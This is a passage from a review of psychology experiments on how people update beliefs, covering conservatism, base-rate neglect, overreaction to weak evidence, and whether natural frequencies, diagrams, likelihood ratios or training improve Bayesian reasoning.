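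This effect probably causes some of the conservatism in averaged probabilities, but it can't explain the main results. It doesn't distort medians, and Du Charme used the median of the logarithm of the odds. Kahneman and Tversky's card problem also gave a median of 70% when the correct answer was almost 100%. In the stick experiments, the researchers fitted lines to the logarithm of each student's odds, and symmetrical errors on that scale would scatter the points around the line without making it flatter. Random error could explain these results only if it entered earlier, while people were judging the evidence, and made them rely more on a typical value.

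### Doubting the source

Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, suggest that people may be right to update less than the experimenter expects. Participants know only what the experimenter tells and shows them, and they may suspect a trick because psychologists often deceive participants. That suspicion would have been justified in many of the classic chip experiments, where the draws were not random. The experimenter could feel which chip was which and choose the colour.

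An example shows how doubt weakens evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening if a hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 10. You did not see the event, but a source reports it. When such an event happens the source reports it 90% of the time, and when it doesn't happen the source reports it anyway 10% of the time. The probability of getting the report is then

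- if the hypothesis is true: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50
- if the hypothesis is false: 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

The report's likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.14, or about 3.6. This is lower than the event's own ratio because some reports are false. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of a false report is 9.5%, while the chance of a correct one is only 4.5%. If the event had only a 0.5% chance when the hypothesis is false, its own ratio would be 100, but the report's ratio would rise only to 4.8. No report from this source can have a ratio above 9, which is 90% divided by 10%.

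A person could therefore state a likelihood ratio of 10 for the event and revise their odds by a factor of only 3.6 without making a mistake in either. To compare the two numbers, a researcher would need to know whether the person was judging the event or the report.

Corner and colleagues simulated a participant who thinks the experimenter reports each colour correctly only 60% of the time. Like real participants, the simulated one was conservative, and more so with 70–30 bags than with 60–40 bags. But the difference was very small, with their formula giving accuracy ratios of about 0.19 and 0.20 respectively. The ratios for Phillips and Edwards's students ranged from 1.42 with 55–45 bags to 0.32 with 85–15 bags, and this kind of distrust cannot produce a ratio above 1. The simulated participant also discounts the first chip as heavily as the tenth, whereas real people are usually more accurate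 with a single draw.

Corner and colleagues propose letting participants draw the chips themselves to see whether conservatism disappears. Without such a test, distrust is a plausible reason for some of the conservatism in the laboratory, although it doesn't fit the pattern of errors well. Outside the laboratory, distrust is a good reason for caution.

### Which explanations survive

Misperception of single items is a poor general explanation of conservatism, because when a single height, fish or stick was moderately strong evidence, people judged its strength about right or too high. The explanation still holds for some kinds of evidence, such as observations that are rare under both hypotheses and samples that closely resemble what one hypothesis would usually produce. People can also misjudge a whole sample because they have the wrong idea of how samples vary. This makes misperception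 hard to distinguish from misaggregation, since the same answer can come from misreading the sample or from failing to combine the evidence from each chip in it.

Averaging has the best support when evidence arrives in sequence, because it alone predicts that weak favourable evidence will lower people's confidence. Response bias is more convincing for very large odds, including those from a single strong item. A person may easily do both, averaging several items and also hesitating to report the strongest ones at full value. Lopes likewise thought that all three classic errors probably occur, with misaggregation the most important.

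The experiments don't suggest that people will consistently understate a likelihood ratio of 3 or 5 when the evidence is simple and they know the populations it comes from. They do give good reason to distrust the ratio a person states for evidence that would justify thousands to one, or for a large body of evidence judged all at once.

Some results don't fit any of these explanations. Du Charme describes three experiments in which the proportion of one colour could be anything from 0 to 100%, and people estimated a range for it or gave a full probability distribution. Their answers were close to correct or too confident, even though they had to combine many draws. Other experimenters found that people respond more to evidence for the hypothesis they already favour than to evidence against it, but Du Charme and a colleague had found the reverse.

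Overreaction to weak evidence is harder still to explain. When the stick populations overlapped most, students who judged single sticks had a mean evidence weight of 1.77, so they would treat a likelihood ratio of 2 as if it were about 3.4. Reluctance to give extreme answers, distrust of the experimenter and doubts about large samples would all make people too cautious, so they can't explain why people sometimes overreact to a single weak clue.

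## When do people ignore base rates or update too much?

People can update too much because they give too little weight to what they knew before (base-rate neglect) or because they overrate the new evidence. As Benjamin tells it, Amos Tversky, whom Edwards had mentored, gave a guest lecture on conservatism to Daniel Kahneman's graduate class in 1968–69. Kahneman didn't believe that people update too little, partly because they so often jump to conclusions from very little evidence. The two men began working together, and in 1973 they published the study that made base-rate neglect well known.

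### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches. One described Jack, a careful, ambitious 45-year-old who has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They told one group that the sketch was drawn at random from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then judged the probability that Jack was an engineer.

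The design works even though nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a love of puzzles. Both groups read the same sketch, so they should have multiplied the same ratio by different prior odds, 3 to 7 in one group and 7 to 3 in the other. The second group's final odds should therefore have been 5.4 times as high as the first's. Averaged over Jack and four similar sketches, the answers were 50% and 55%, so the second group's odds were only 1.2 times as high, which corresponds to a prior weight d of about 0.12.

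The two groups read the same sketch, but their answers imply likelihood ratios in opposite directions. Moving from 30% to 50% implies a ratio of 2.3 in favour of engineer, while moving from 70% to 55% implies a ratio of 1.9 in favour of lawyer.

The participants understood the base rates, since they gave them as their answers when they had no sketch. But when they read about Dick, an able and well-liked man whose description fitted either profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups. Later experiments with uninformative sketches like Dick's have had mixed results, and in some of them people gave the base rate. Base-rate neglect with informative sketches has held up better, although it is often only partial.

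Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how much Jack resembles a typical engineer and report that as a probability, which they called judging by representativeness. The number of engineers in the set doesn't change the resemblance, so it doesn't affect the answer. Critics such as Gerd Gigerenzer have complained that representativeness is too vague and merely renames intuitive judgment.

Representativeness sometimes comes close to a likelihood ratio, however. In a survey by Tversky and Kahneman, 65% of students said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of Hollywood actresses than being a Democrat. Yet 83% of another group thought that more actresses were Democrats than had been divorced more than four times. That many divorces are unusual even in Hollywood but far more unusual elsewhere, and a likelihood ratio compares these two rates. So a person who judges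 by resemblance might rate the evidence quite well and still give a poor final probability. Judging by resemblance doesn't always work, since Lopes's students went wrong by asking how closely a sample of parts resembled a working machine's usual output.

### The cab problem

People also neglect base rates when there is no personality to compare with a stereotype. In Kahneman and Tversky's cab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. A court tests the witness in similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time and names the wrong colour 20% of the time. Participants must estimate the probability that the cab was Green.

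The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. The prior odds on Green are 15 to 85, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a 41% probability that the cab was Green. It was more likely Blue, because there are so many Blue cabs for the witness to mistake for Green ones.

Maya Bar-Hillel gave this problem to high-school graduates in a 1980 study. The most common answer was 80%, which 36% of them gave, and only about 10% came close to the correct answer of 41%. An answer of 80% implies that the witness's report has a likelihood ratio of about 23, when the actual ratio is 4. Other researchers got a similar result when 99% of the cabs were Blue, and economists found widespread base-rate neglect in a representative sample of 988 Germans.

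Bar-Hillel argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems, then use the most relevant item and neglect the rest. In interviews that supported her view, many participants said they thought the colours of the city's cabs had nothing to do with this accident. Tversky and Kahneman tried a version in which 85% of the city's cab accidents involve Blue cabs. This suggests that Blue drivers cause more accidents, and far fewer people neglected the base rate. Bar-Hillel instead made the evidence less specific. Her witness didn't see the cab but remembered hearing an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. The neglect largely disappeared, although the likelihood ratio was still 4.

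### Confusing two conditional probabilities

Some people may answer 80% because they confuse two probabilities. The court measured P(E|H), the probability that the witness says "Green" if the cab is Green. The correct answer is P(H|E), the probability that the cab is Green if the witness says "Green". The two can be very different. For example, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people are professional basketball players.

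The cab problem can't show which mistake a person has made. Someone who confuses the two probabilities answers 80%, and so does someone who uses the likelihood ratio of 4 correctly but ignores the base rate. The disease problem from the first section can separate the two mistakes. A person who confuses the probabilities will say 96%, the share of ill people who test positive. The ratio of 12 also takes false positives into account, so a person who applies it but ignores how rare the disease is will say 92%.

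This confusion can affect anyone asked for a likelihood ratio. Someone who reverses both conditional probabilities divides P(H|E) by P(not-H|E), which gives the posterior odds. In the cab problem, a person who made this mistake but did the arithmetic correctly would state a ratio of 12/17, or about 0.7. Because that is below 1, the witness's report of "Green" would count as evidence for Blue. If a colleague then multiplied the ratio by the prior odds, the probability of Green would fall to 11%, because the calculation would count the rarity of Green cabs twice.

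The mistake can't be detected when the prior odds are even, because the posterior odds then equal the likelihood ratio. Many chip experiments used even priors, so good answers in them don't guarantee that people would distinguish the two probabilities when the prior odds are uneven.

### How much weight does the prior get?

Benjamin's meta-analysis also estimates the prior weight, d, from how far people's answers shift when the prior is unequal rather than even. When people saw all the evidence at once, d was 0.60, or 0.43 in experiments that paid for accuracy. When the evidence arrived piece by piece, d averaged 0.88 across several papers, with an evidence weight, c, of 0.53.

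For a disease with prior odds of 1 to 49, a person with a d of 0.60 reasons as if the odds were about 1 to 10. With a d of 0.43, the person reasons as if the odds were about 1 to 5, and with a d of 0.88, about 1 to 31. The individual estimates of d from the piece-by-piece experiments range from 0.51 to 1.88, so people don't always underuse the prior.

Jonathan Koehler similarly concluded in his 1996 literature review that people almost always use base rates to some extent, so the complete neglect seen in the cab problem is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), a commentary on his article, argues that the fallacy may not even be definable in natural settings. The experiments depend on information dividing cleanly into a base rate and facts about the individual case, and on people making judgments in two stages. But a doctor who knows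 that a patient smokes could treat that as part of the prior or as evidence.

This is a good reason to hesitate before accusing a doctor or a juror of neglecting the base rate. Even in the cab problem, a participant could reasonably wonder whether 85% of the cabs near the accident that night were Blue. It is a weaker objection to the experiments with urns, where the experimenter states the prior and nobody has to decide what counts as one. Practice doesn't fully solve the problem either, since extensive training with feedback reduces the neglect but does not remove it. (Restating problems as counts of people also helps in many studies, as the next section discusses.)

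### How one person can show both biases

A 1992 experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky found conservatism and base-rate neglect in the same answers. They told people that a coin, when spun, came up heads either 60% or 40% of the time. They then gave a prior probability that it was the 60% coin and the result of ten spins. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin reanalyse the median answers in *Base-Rate Neglect* (2019). Eight heads in ten spins give a likelihood ratio of 11.4 for the 60% coin, whatever the prior.

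| Prior probability | Correct answer | Median answer | Likelihood ratio the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 80% | 36 |
| 33% | 85% | 77% | 6.7 |
| 50% | 92% | 80% | 4 |
| 67% | 96% | 83% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 99% | 93% | 1.4 |

People who started at 10% updated too much, and everyone else updated too little. The row with the even prior isolates the evidence weight, and there people treated a ratio of 11.4 as 4, a c of 0.57. Their answers with even priors matched the proportion of heads, such as 60% for six heads and 70% for seven. Samples of five heads and five tails isolate the prior weight, because they are no evidence either way. After such a sample, people with a prior of 90% answered 60%, a d of only 0.18, but people with a prior of 33% correctly stayed at 33%.

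So conservatism and base-rate neglect are compatible. They push the final answer in opposite directions when the evidence contradicts the prior, as in the first section's disease example. When the evidence and the prior support the same conclusion, both biases make the answer too moderate.

Sometimes evidence for a hypothesis makes people believe it less. In Griffin and Tversky's experiment, people who started out 90% sure that a coin was biased to land heads 60% of the time fell to 70% after six heads and to 85% after seven, although both results favour that hypothesis. Similarly, in Bar-Hillel's urn experiment, a base rate of 80% and a sample with a likelihood ratio of 9 both favoured the same kind of urn, but the most common answer was 75%, which is lower than the base rate alone.

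The equation with c and d shows when this will happen. A person whose d is 0.6 in effect shrinks prior odds of 9 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. For the person's confidence to rise, the likelihood ratio of the new evidence must exceed about 2.4 if they give the evidence full weight, or about 5.8 if their c is 0.5. In the experiment, confidence fell after seven heads, which have a ratio of 5.1, and rose after eight, which have a ratio of 11.4.

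People can lose confidence without receiving any evidence. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) drew beads from one of two boxes. After two beads that favoured one box, participants put its probability at 69.9% on average. The experimenters then drew a "sample" containing no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.87 for the empty sample. When the empty sample came first, participants stayed at 50%, so they apparently knew it was uninformative. Being asked to revise seems to be enough to make people discount what they already believe. But averaging, discussed in the previous section, would also explain the fall if people treated the empty sample as a neutral item, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

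If people discount their prior at every revision, they discount old evidence repeatedly. With a d of 0.88, a piece of evidence keeps only about 28% of its original weight after ten further revisions. Benjamin and colleagues show that such a person never becomes certain, however much evidence arrives, and that their beliefs keep shifting with the latest evidence. They also point out that famous examples like the cab problem give a misleading picture of base-rate neglect, because the evidence in them contradicts the prior, while evidence usually agrees with it. Suppose 5% of people have a disease and a test is right 90% of the time for both ill and healthy people. About 86% of results are negative, and after one of these a person who ignores the base rate goes from 95% sure of being healthy to 90% sure, when the right answer is over 99%.

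The setting of a problem also affects which bias appears. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, reports an experiment from 1988 in which 48 people at the University of Konstanz solved problems with the same structure about urns and cabs. The base rate averaged 15%, and each ball or witness was right 77.5% of the time on average. Some problems had one ball or witness and others had three that agreed. These are the results for problems worded as probabilities, with implied ratios calculated from the average answers:

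| Problem | Answer, one item | Implied ratio | Answer, three items | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 38% | 3.4 | 88% | 41 |
| Urns | 38% | 3.5 | 36% | 3.2 |
| Cabs | 60% | 8.5 | 72% | 14 |
| Cabs, with a causal base rate | 65% | 11 | 71% | 14 |

People overreacted to one witness in the cab problem and underreacted to three. In the urn problem, their average answer after one ball was 38%, which matched the correct answer only by accident. Only 29% of people came close to that answer, while 35% gave roughly the base rate and 25% roughly the accuracy of the ball. They seemed to ignore two more balls. In the ordinary cab problem, 60% gave the witness's accuracy and 2% were about right. The causal base rate did not help here, contrary to Tversky and Kahneman's result.

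Kopp suggests that the prior and the evidence compete for limited attention, so people who give more weight to one give less to the other. On this account, urn problems draw attention to the prior, and eyewitness problems draw it to the evidence. In the simplest version of the model, the two weights, c and d, add up to 1. Benjamin's averages for evidence that arrives piece by piece add up to 1.41, and Kopp lets the total vary between 1 and 2 to allow for such cases. He devised the model after seeing the data and has not yet fitted it or tested it against other models, so it describes the pattern better than it explains it.

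### Overreacting to weak evidence

Base-rate neglect can't explain why people overreact to a weak clue when the prior odds are even, because d, the weight on the prior odds, then makes no difference. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) propose that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. This would explain both the overreaction and conservatism.

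Someone may know that a new poll is good for a candidate but have no idea how good. The sensible response is to update as though the poll were of average strength, which will be too much if it is weak and too little if it is strong. Most people have some idea of the strength, so they start from their own estimate and move it towards the average. The less reliable their estimate, the further they should move it. This only works if they know the direction of the evidence. People who can't tell whether it is good or bad for the candidate will move towards not updating at all.

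In one version of the theory, a person perceives evidence of true strength S as having strength k × S^β, where S is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A perfect judge has k = 1 and β = 1. If β is below 1, perceived strength rises less than proportionally with true strength, so the evidence weight c falls as the evidence gets stronger instead of staying fixed.

They tested this with 500 people recruited online. The participants saw one card from either a green or a purple deck, each equally likely, and judged which deck it came from. One deck had mostly diamonds and the other had mostly spades in the same proportion. The proportion varied from barely over half to about 95%, so the likelihood ratio of a card ranged from 1.02 to 20. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact ratio hard to work out. Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and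 people did treat stronger cards as stronger. But their answers varied too little. The fitted values were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β, which give the following results:

| Correct likelihood ratio | Ratio people acted on |
|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 7.6 |

On the logarithmic scale, people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as they were. They overreacted when the majority suit made up less than 60% of a deck, a likelihood ratio below 1.5, and underreacted when it made up two thirds or more. The fitted curve changes from overreaction to underreaction at 64%, a ratio of about 1.8. Earlier experiments with a single draw from mirror-image bags had never used a majority below 60%, which explains why they found so little overreaction.

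The error for a single weak card is small, but it could compound over many cards. Ten independent cards, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should together multiply the odds by 2.6. Someone who updated after each card and treated its ratio as 1.16 would multiply the odds by 4.4.

A follow-up with another 500 people varied the prior as well, using one green deck and one, two or three blue ones. It found the same pattern, with the crossing at 68%. People gave the prior almost its full weight, so base-rate neglect didn't cause the result. Other findings also fit the theory. The effect was larger in people whose answers were more erratic and in those who scored worse on a short test of reflective thinking, and it shrank with practice.

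Card decks might make people treat the task as a maths exam, so Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to judge a team's chance of winning as shots went in or missed. The researchers started each scenario with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters and told the fans the team's chance at that point. A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about the winner than the same basket early on. Compared with a calculator based on past games, the fans gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the proper weight and shots in the fourth quarter less than two thirds of it. The calculator only estimates the right answer, but the researchers got very similar figures with versions they built themselves. They found the same pattern in betting and financial markets, using a test, explained in a later section, of how much beliefs move.

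The point where overreaction turns into underreaction was different in each setting. It was at a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in the fitted curve for basketball, compared with 1.8 for cards. In the stick experiments from the previous section, students overstated the strength of evidence from single sticks, whose typical ratio was about 3.6. These differences are compatible with the theory, because what counts as middling strength should depend on the kind of evidence people expect, but the theory doesn't predict where the middle will be. So someone correcting a stated ratio of 2 can't tell from the theory whether to raise or lower it.

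### Strength, weight and the rival hypothesis

Griffin and Tversky had an earlier explanation for why people sometimes update too much and sometimes too little. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme or striking it is) from its weight (how much it deserves to count). In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warm the praise is, and the weight is how well the writer knows the candidate. People form an impression from the strength and then adjust it too little for the weight. With coins, the proportion of heads is the strength and the number of spins is the weight, so people overreact to a lopsided small sample and underreact to a large one that is nearly even.

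Griffin and Tversky found overreaction to samples of three and five and underreaction to samples of nine or more. Benjamin notes that overreaction to such small samples is unusual, and a replication with better financial incentives found underreaction at every size after adjusting for attitudes to risk. The effect of sample size also seems to be separate from the shrinking that Augenblick and colleagues describe. In their card experiment, people reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, by about the same amount whether the evidence was weak or strong.

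Another of Griffin and Tversky's experiments raises more serious doubts about how well people judge likelihood ratios. People compared a process that produces a certain result 60% of the time with a rival that produces it either 50% or 25% of the time. They learned that the result had occurred ten times in twelve and judged how likely it was that the 60% process was responsible. Against the 50% rival, the likelihood ratio is about 4, and the median answer of 85% implies a ratio of 5.7. Against the 25% rival, the ratio is about 1,800, and the median answer of 90% implies a ratio of 9. The evidence was hundreds of times stronger in the second case, but the median answer was only five points higher. Griffin and Tversky suggested that people mostly ask how well the evidence fits the hypothesis in front of them (the numerator of the likelihood ratio) and pay too little attention to how well it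 fits the rival (the denominator).

The theory of strength and weight covers many results, but applying it requires deciding which feature of the evidence is its strength and which is its weight. Benjamin objects that this leaves the hard part, defining representativeness, undone. Augenblick and colleagues give a more precise account, but it covers only evidence whose direction is clear.

Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, give another reason for overreaction, which applies only when there are more than two hypotheses. Suppose an asset could be any of five types, all equally likely, with chances of a price rise of 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. After one rise, the probability of the 70% type should go from 20% to 28%. But people can't attend to five possibilities at once, so they concentrate on the type that a rise best represents, the 70% one, and give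 it too much probability. They then process the information imprecisely, which makes them underreact. This imprecision has the larger effect when there are only two types, so people underreact overall, but they overreact when there are many types because the misplaced attention then has the larger effect.

Their experiments with bags of coloured balls support this. People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, as in the older studies, but most overreacted when there were three, and the overreaction grew as the number of bags rose to eleven. Ba and colleagues found that imprecise processing alone could explain the results with two bags but explained those with three much less well. This limits what the classic experiments can show, because most of them gave people only two hypotheses. The catch-all alternatives that worried Edwards may have the same effect as a large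 number of bags, since each covers many possibilities.

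## Do natural frequencies and other formats correct the errors?

People solve many more of these problems when the numbers come as natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined population, instead of percentages. A standard example concerns breast-cancer screening. A woman of forty who attends screening has a 1% probability of having breast cancer. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%, and if she does not, it is 9.6%. How probable is it that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer? With percentages, the calculation is

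- cancer and a positive result: 1% × 80% = 0.8%
- no cancer and a positive result: 99% × 9.6% = 9.5%
- share of positive results that come from cancer: 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.5) = 7.8%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. The other 990 do not have cancer, but 95 of them also test positive. That makes 103 positive results, of which 8 (7.8%) come from women with cancer.

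In the version with counts, whoever wrote the problem has already done the two multiplications by the base rate, so the reader only has to divide 8 by the sum of 8 and 95. The reader can ignore the fact that 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, because 8 and 95 already reflect how rare it is.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind, including the cab problem. They accepted an answer only if the student's written working was also sound. Students solved 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. When the problems gave percentages that were already multiplied (0.8% and 10.3% in the mammogram problem), students solved 28%, so skipping the multiplication explains only part of the gain. In the ordinary percentage version, about 15% of answers repeated the test's hit rate. Another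 7% subtracted the false-positive rate from the hit rate; dividing the hit rate by the false-positive rate would have given the likelihood ratio.

Rewording a probability as a share of a group does not help. In a second experiment, students did no better with "80% of women with cancer" than with "a probability of 80%". Kopp also found that relative frequencies reduced neither conservatism nor base-rate neglect.

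McDowell and Jacobs's (2016) meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, covers twenty years of this research. On average, 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Many later researchers quote these figures. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) do so in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, a study of why three quarters of people still fail even with natural frequencies.

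Weber and colleagues had 180 students, most of them training to teach mathematics, write out their calculations for one problem in each format. Of the students who received counts, 49% turned them back into percentages. Only 18% of those who received percentages turned them into counts. These are the results for a problem about heroin addiction:

| Format given | Format used in the calculation | Correct |
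|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Counts | Percentages | 9% |

The format students used in their calculations mattered far more than the format they were given. Students chose their own method, so those who used counts may have understood the problem better. But the strongest mathematicians in the sample were no more likely than the rest to use counts, which makes ability a less likely explanation. The 49% may be higher than usual because the question asked for a "proportion", while most studies ask "how many out of how many".

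The wording of the question can remove the benefit altogether. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* used the wording "what is the likelihood", and about 14.5% of people answered correctly with either format. The size of the benefit also varies for other reasons. Cosmides and Tooby found that 72% of participants succeeded with natural frequencies, but Sloman and colleagues got 51% and then 31% when they repeated the experiment. Results tend to be better when participants attend selective universities and are paid.

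### Why do counts help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage propose an evolutionary explanation. Animals and early humans learned about the world by encountering cases one at a time and keeping count, whereas percentages are a recent invention. The mind may therefore have a good procedure for such inferences that works only on counts, just as a pocket calculator can multiply but not with Roman numerals.

Barbey and Sloman (2007), in *Base-rate respect*, argue instead that natural frequencies help because they show which groups are part of which others. The 8 women belong to both the 10 with cancer and the 103 with positive results. On this "nested-sets" account, anything that makes these relations clear should help, whether or not it uses counts.

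Several experiments that Barbey and Sloman review separate the two ideas. Laura Macchi wrote versions of a problem that either did or did not make clear which numbers were parts of which, using both counts and probabilities:

| | Parts and wholes clear | Parts and wholes unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 40% correct | 3% correct |
| Probabilities | 33% or 36%, depending on the wording | 6% correct |

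Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez described a single patient in terms of chances. He had 4 chances in 100 of being infected, and 3 of those 4 were associated with a positive test, as were 12 of the other 96. When asked directly for the chance of infection after a positive test, 8% of students were right. When asked first how many of the 100 chances were associated with a positive test, and then how many of those were associated with infection, 43% were right. With counts of people instead of chances, the figures were 18% and 58%. Asking in two steps made much more difference than using counts.

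Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have replied that counts from unrelated samples were never natural frequencies, and that their original account already included the relations between groups and subgroups. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) describe these exchanges in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* and think the two accounts overlap a good deal. A supporter of natural frequencies can also argue that "3 of the 4 chances" is really a count, but Barbey and Sloman reject this because chances describe a single event, not a series of observed cases.

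The dispute is now mainly about the evolutionary claim, which word problems test poorly. An experiment by Gluck and Bower is more relevant because participants saw cases one by one. They diagnosed 250 imaginary patients and learned after each one whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards, participants estimated how often patients with each symptom had each disease, and their estimates followed how diagnostic the symptom seemed, not how common the disease was. If people had an evolved ability to keep an accurate tally and reason from it, they should have done better.

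Barbey and Sloman also attribute the errors to a fast, associative system of thought and the correct answers to a slower, rule-based one. This part of their account has less support. In a commentary, Newell and Hayes (2007) found the case for nested sets persuasive but the two-system theory underspecified.

### Diagrams, likelihood ratios and logarithms

Diagrams help about as much as natural frequencies do. A tree diagram splits the 1,000 women into 10 and 990, then splits each group by test result. A grid shows one symbol per woman. Fenwick and colleagues report that in McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, adding a visual aid raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 26% when problems used probabilities and from 24% to 47% when they used natural frequencies. In experiments by Miroslav Sirota and colleagues, making the symbols look more like real people did not help, which is some evidence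 that diagrams work by showing how the groups fit together.

Another approach gives people the likelihood ratio itself. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese tested this in a preregistered trial with 329 medical and psychology students, who all tried both this format and natural frequencies (*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 2025). The natural-frequency version used the same numbers as the mammogram problem. The likelihood-ratio version gave the prior odds of infection as 10 to 990 and told students that a positive test raises the chance of infection eightfold. The correct answer was therefore 80 to 990 after one positive test and 640 to 990 after two.

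| | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after one positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Correct after two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Natural frequencies lose their advantage with a second test because the problem doesn't give the counts for that test. The student has to turn "8 out of 10" and "95 out of 990" back into rates and apply them to the people who tested positive the first time, which leaves about 6 infected people and 9 healthy ones. With a likelihood ratio, the student multiplies by eight again. Among students who got the first answer right, 41% of those using likelihood ratios also got the second right, compared with 10% of those using natural frequencies. Even so, about nine in ten students failed the two-test problem in either format. Many of the errors with odds were in the second number. For instance, some students answered 80 to 920,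 apparently because they thought the two numbers had to add up to 1,000.

The trial also found that students rated the same test as more accurate when they saw it as a likelihood ratio than when they saw the counts, with median ratings of 8 and −12 on a sliding scale. So the format affects how strong people think evidence is, as well as how well they calculate with it.

People find adding easier than multiplying, so putting the odds on a logarithmic scale may also help. In the mammogram problem, the prior odds of 1 to 99 have a base-10 logarithm of about −2.00, and the likelihood ratio of 8.3 has a logarithm of 0.92. They add up to −1.08, or odds of about 1 to 12. *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* (Juslin, 2015) describes an experiment from his team's 2011 paper in which people solved 30 medical problems. Fifteen participants learned only how their scale worked,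 and their answers were closer to Bayes' theorem with logarithms of odds than with probabilities. Fifteen others also learned how to do the calculation. Their typical answer matched the theorem perfectly with logarithms but was still poor with probabilities, which they still seemed to be adding in some way.

This supports the view from earlier experiments that people average or add where they should multiply. But someone who has been taught to add two numbers can do it correctly without understanding why. Juslin makes this point and leaves open whether people could learn to think in such an unfamiliar scale.

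### Teaching and practice

Training can produce larger gains than a change of format alone. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to put probabilities into Bayes' theorem and others to redraw problems as frequency trees or grids. Almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Afterwards, the formula group got about 60% of answers right and the frequency group 75–90%. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to around 20%, while the frequency group had kept most of its gains. However, when the researchers offered a reward for good performance, people who had learned the formula stayed at about 70%, partly because some of them revised the material.

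Later studies found a smaller advantage for natural frequencies. In a study of South Korean medical students, both kinds of training led to about 86% correct answers, and students who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. Fenwick and colleagues argue from such results that people can learn several ways to solve these problems, and that natural frequencies mainly help beginners.

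Some of the improvement may come from practice alone. In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 British adults screening problems in natural frequencies. One group worked through practice problems. Another had the key numbers highlighted and learned whether each answer was right, and a third got the same feedback with an animated diagram. Before practice, 32% to 49% of answers were correct, depending on the group and the question. Immediately afterwards, 54% to 74% were correct, and most of the gain remained 8–10 days later. Neither highlighting nor animation had a consistent advantage over plain practice.

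People also improved on a question they had not practised, such as how many of those who test negative are healthy. This is a fairly weak test of whether the skill transfers, since the new problems mirrored the old ones and had the same numerical answers. The feedback never explained the mistake.

### Judging the ratio itself

In nearly all these experiments, the researcher supplied every number, so participants had to combine a base rate with the strength of the evidence but did not have to judge that strength. Someone who correctly answers "8 out of 103" has not calculated the likelihood ratio.

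Natural frequencies best reveal the final probability, but they can make the likelihood ratio harder to see. Barbey and Sloman give the example of a symptom that appears in 640 of 800 patients with a disease and 160 of 200 patients without it. The symptom's likelihood ratio is 1, because 80% of each group have it. But among people with the symptom, the ill outnumber the healthy by 4 to 1, which looks like strong evidence even though it comes entirely from the prior odds. With groups of equal size, the symptom would appear in 80 out of 100 people in each, and the ratio of 1 would be obvious.

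One-off events are a further problem because there may be no cases to count. Suppose two rival parties might form their first coalition, and one leader has just given a friendly speech about the other. A forecaster has no records of 1,000 such speeches to count from.

One reply is to imagine 100 similar situations. Perhaps the parties form a coalition in 20 of them, and the leader gives a friendly speech in 15 of those 20 and in 20 of the other 80. A coalition then follows 15 of the 35 speeches, or 43%, and the speech has a likelihood ratio of 75% to 25%, or 3. This is a legitimate use of the format, since the counts in many textbook problems are also expected long-run counts rather than records of real people. It should also make the arithmetic easier, and it makes the person consider how often the leader would give the speech without a coalition, which people tend to neglect.

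But the person has to make up the 15 and the 20, and has to judge which situations count as similar. Whole numbers can also be too coarse for strong evidence. If the speech would be very unusual without a coalition, the person might put it in 1 or 2 of the 80 remaining situations. The likelihood ratio would be 60 with 1 and 30 with 2.

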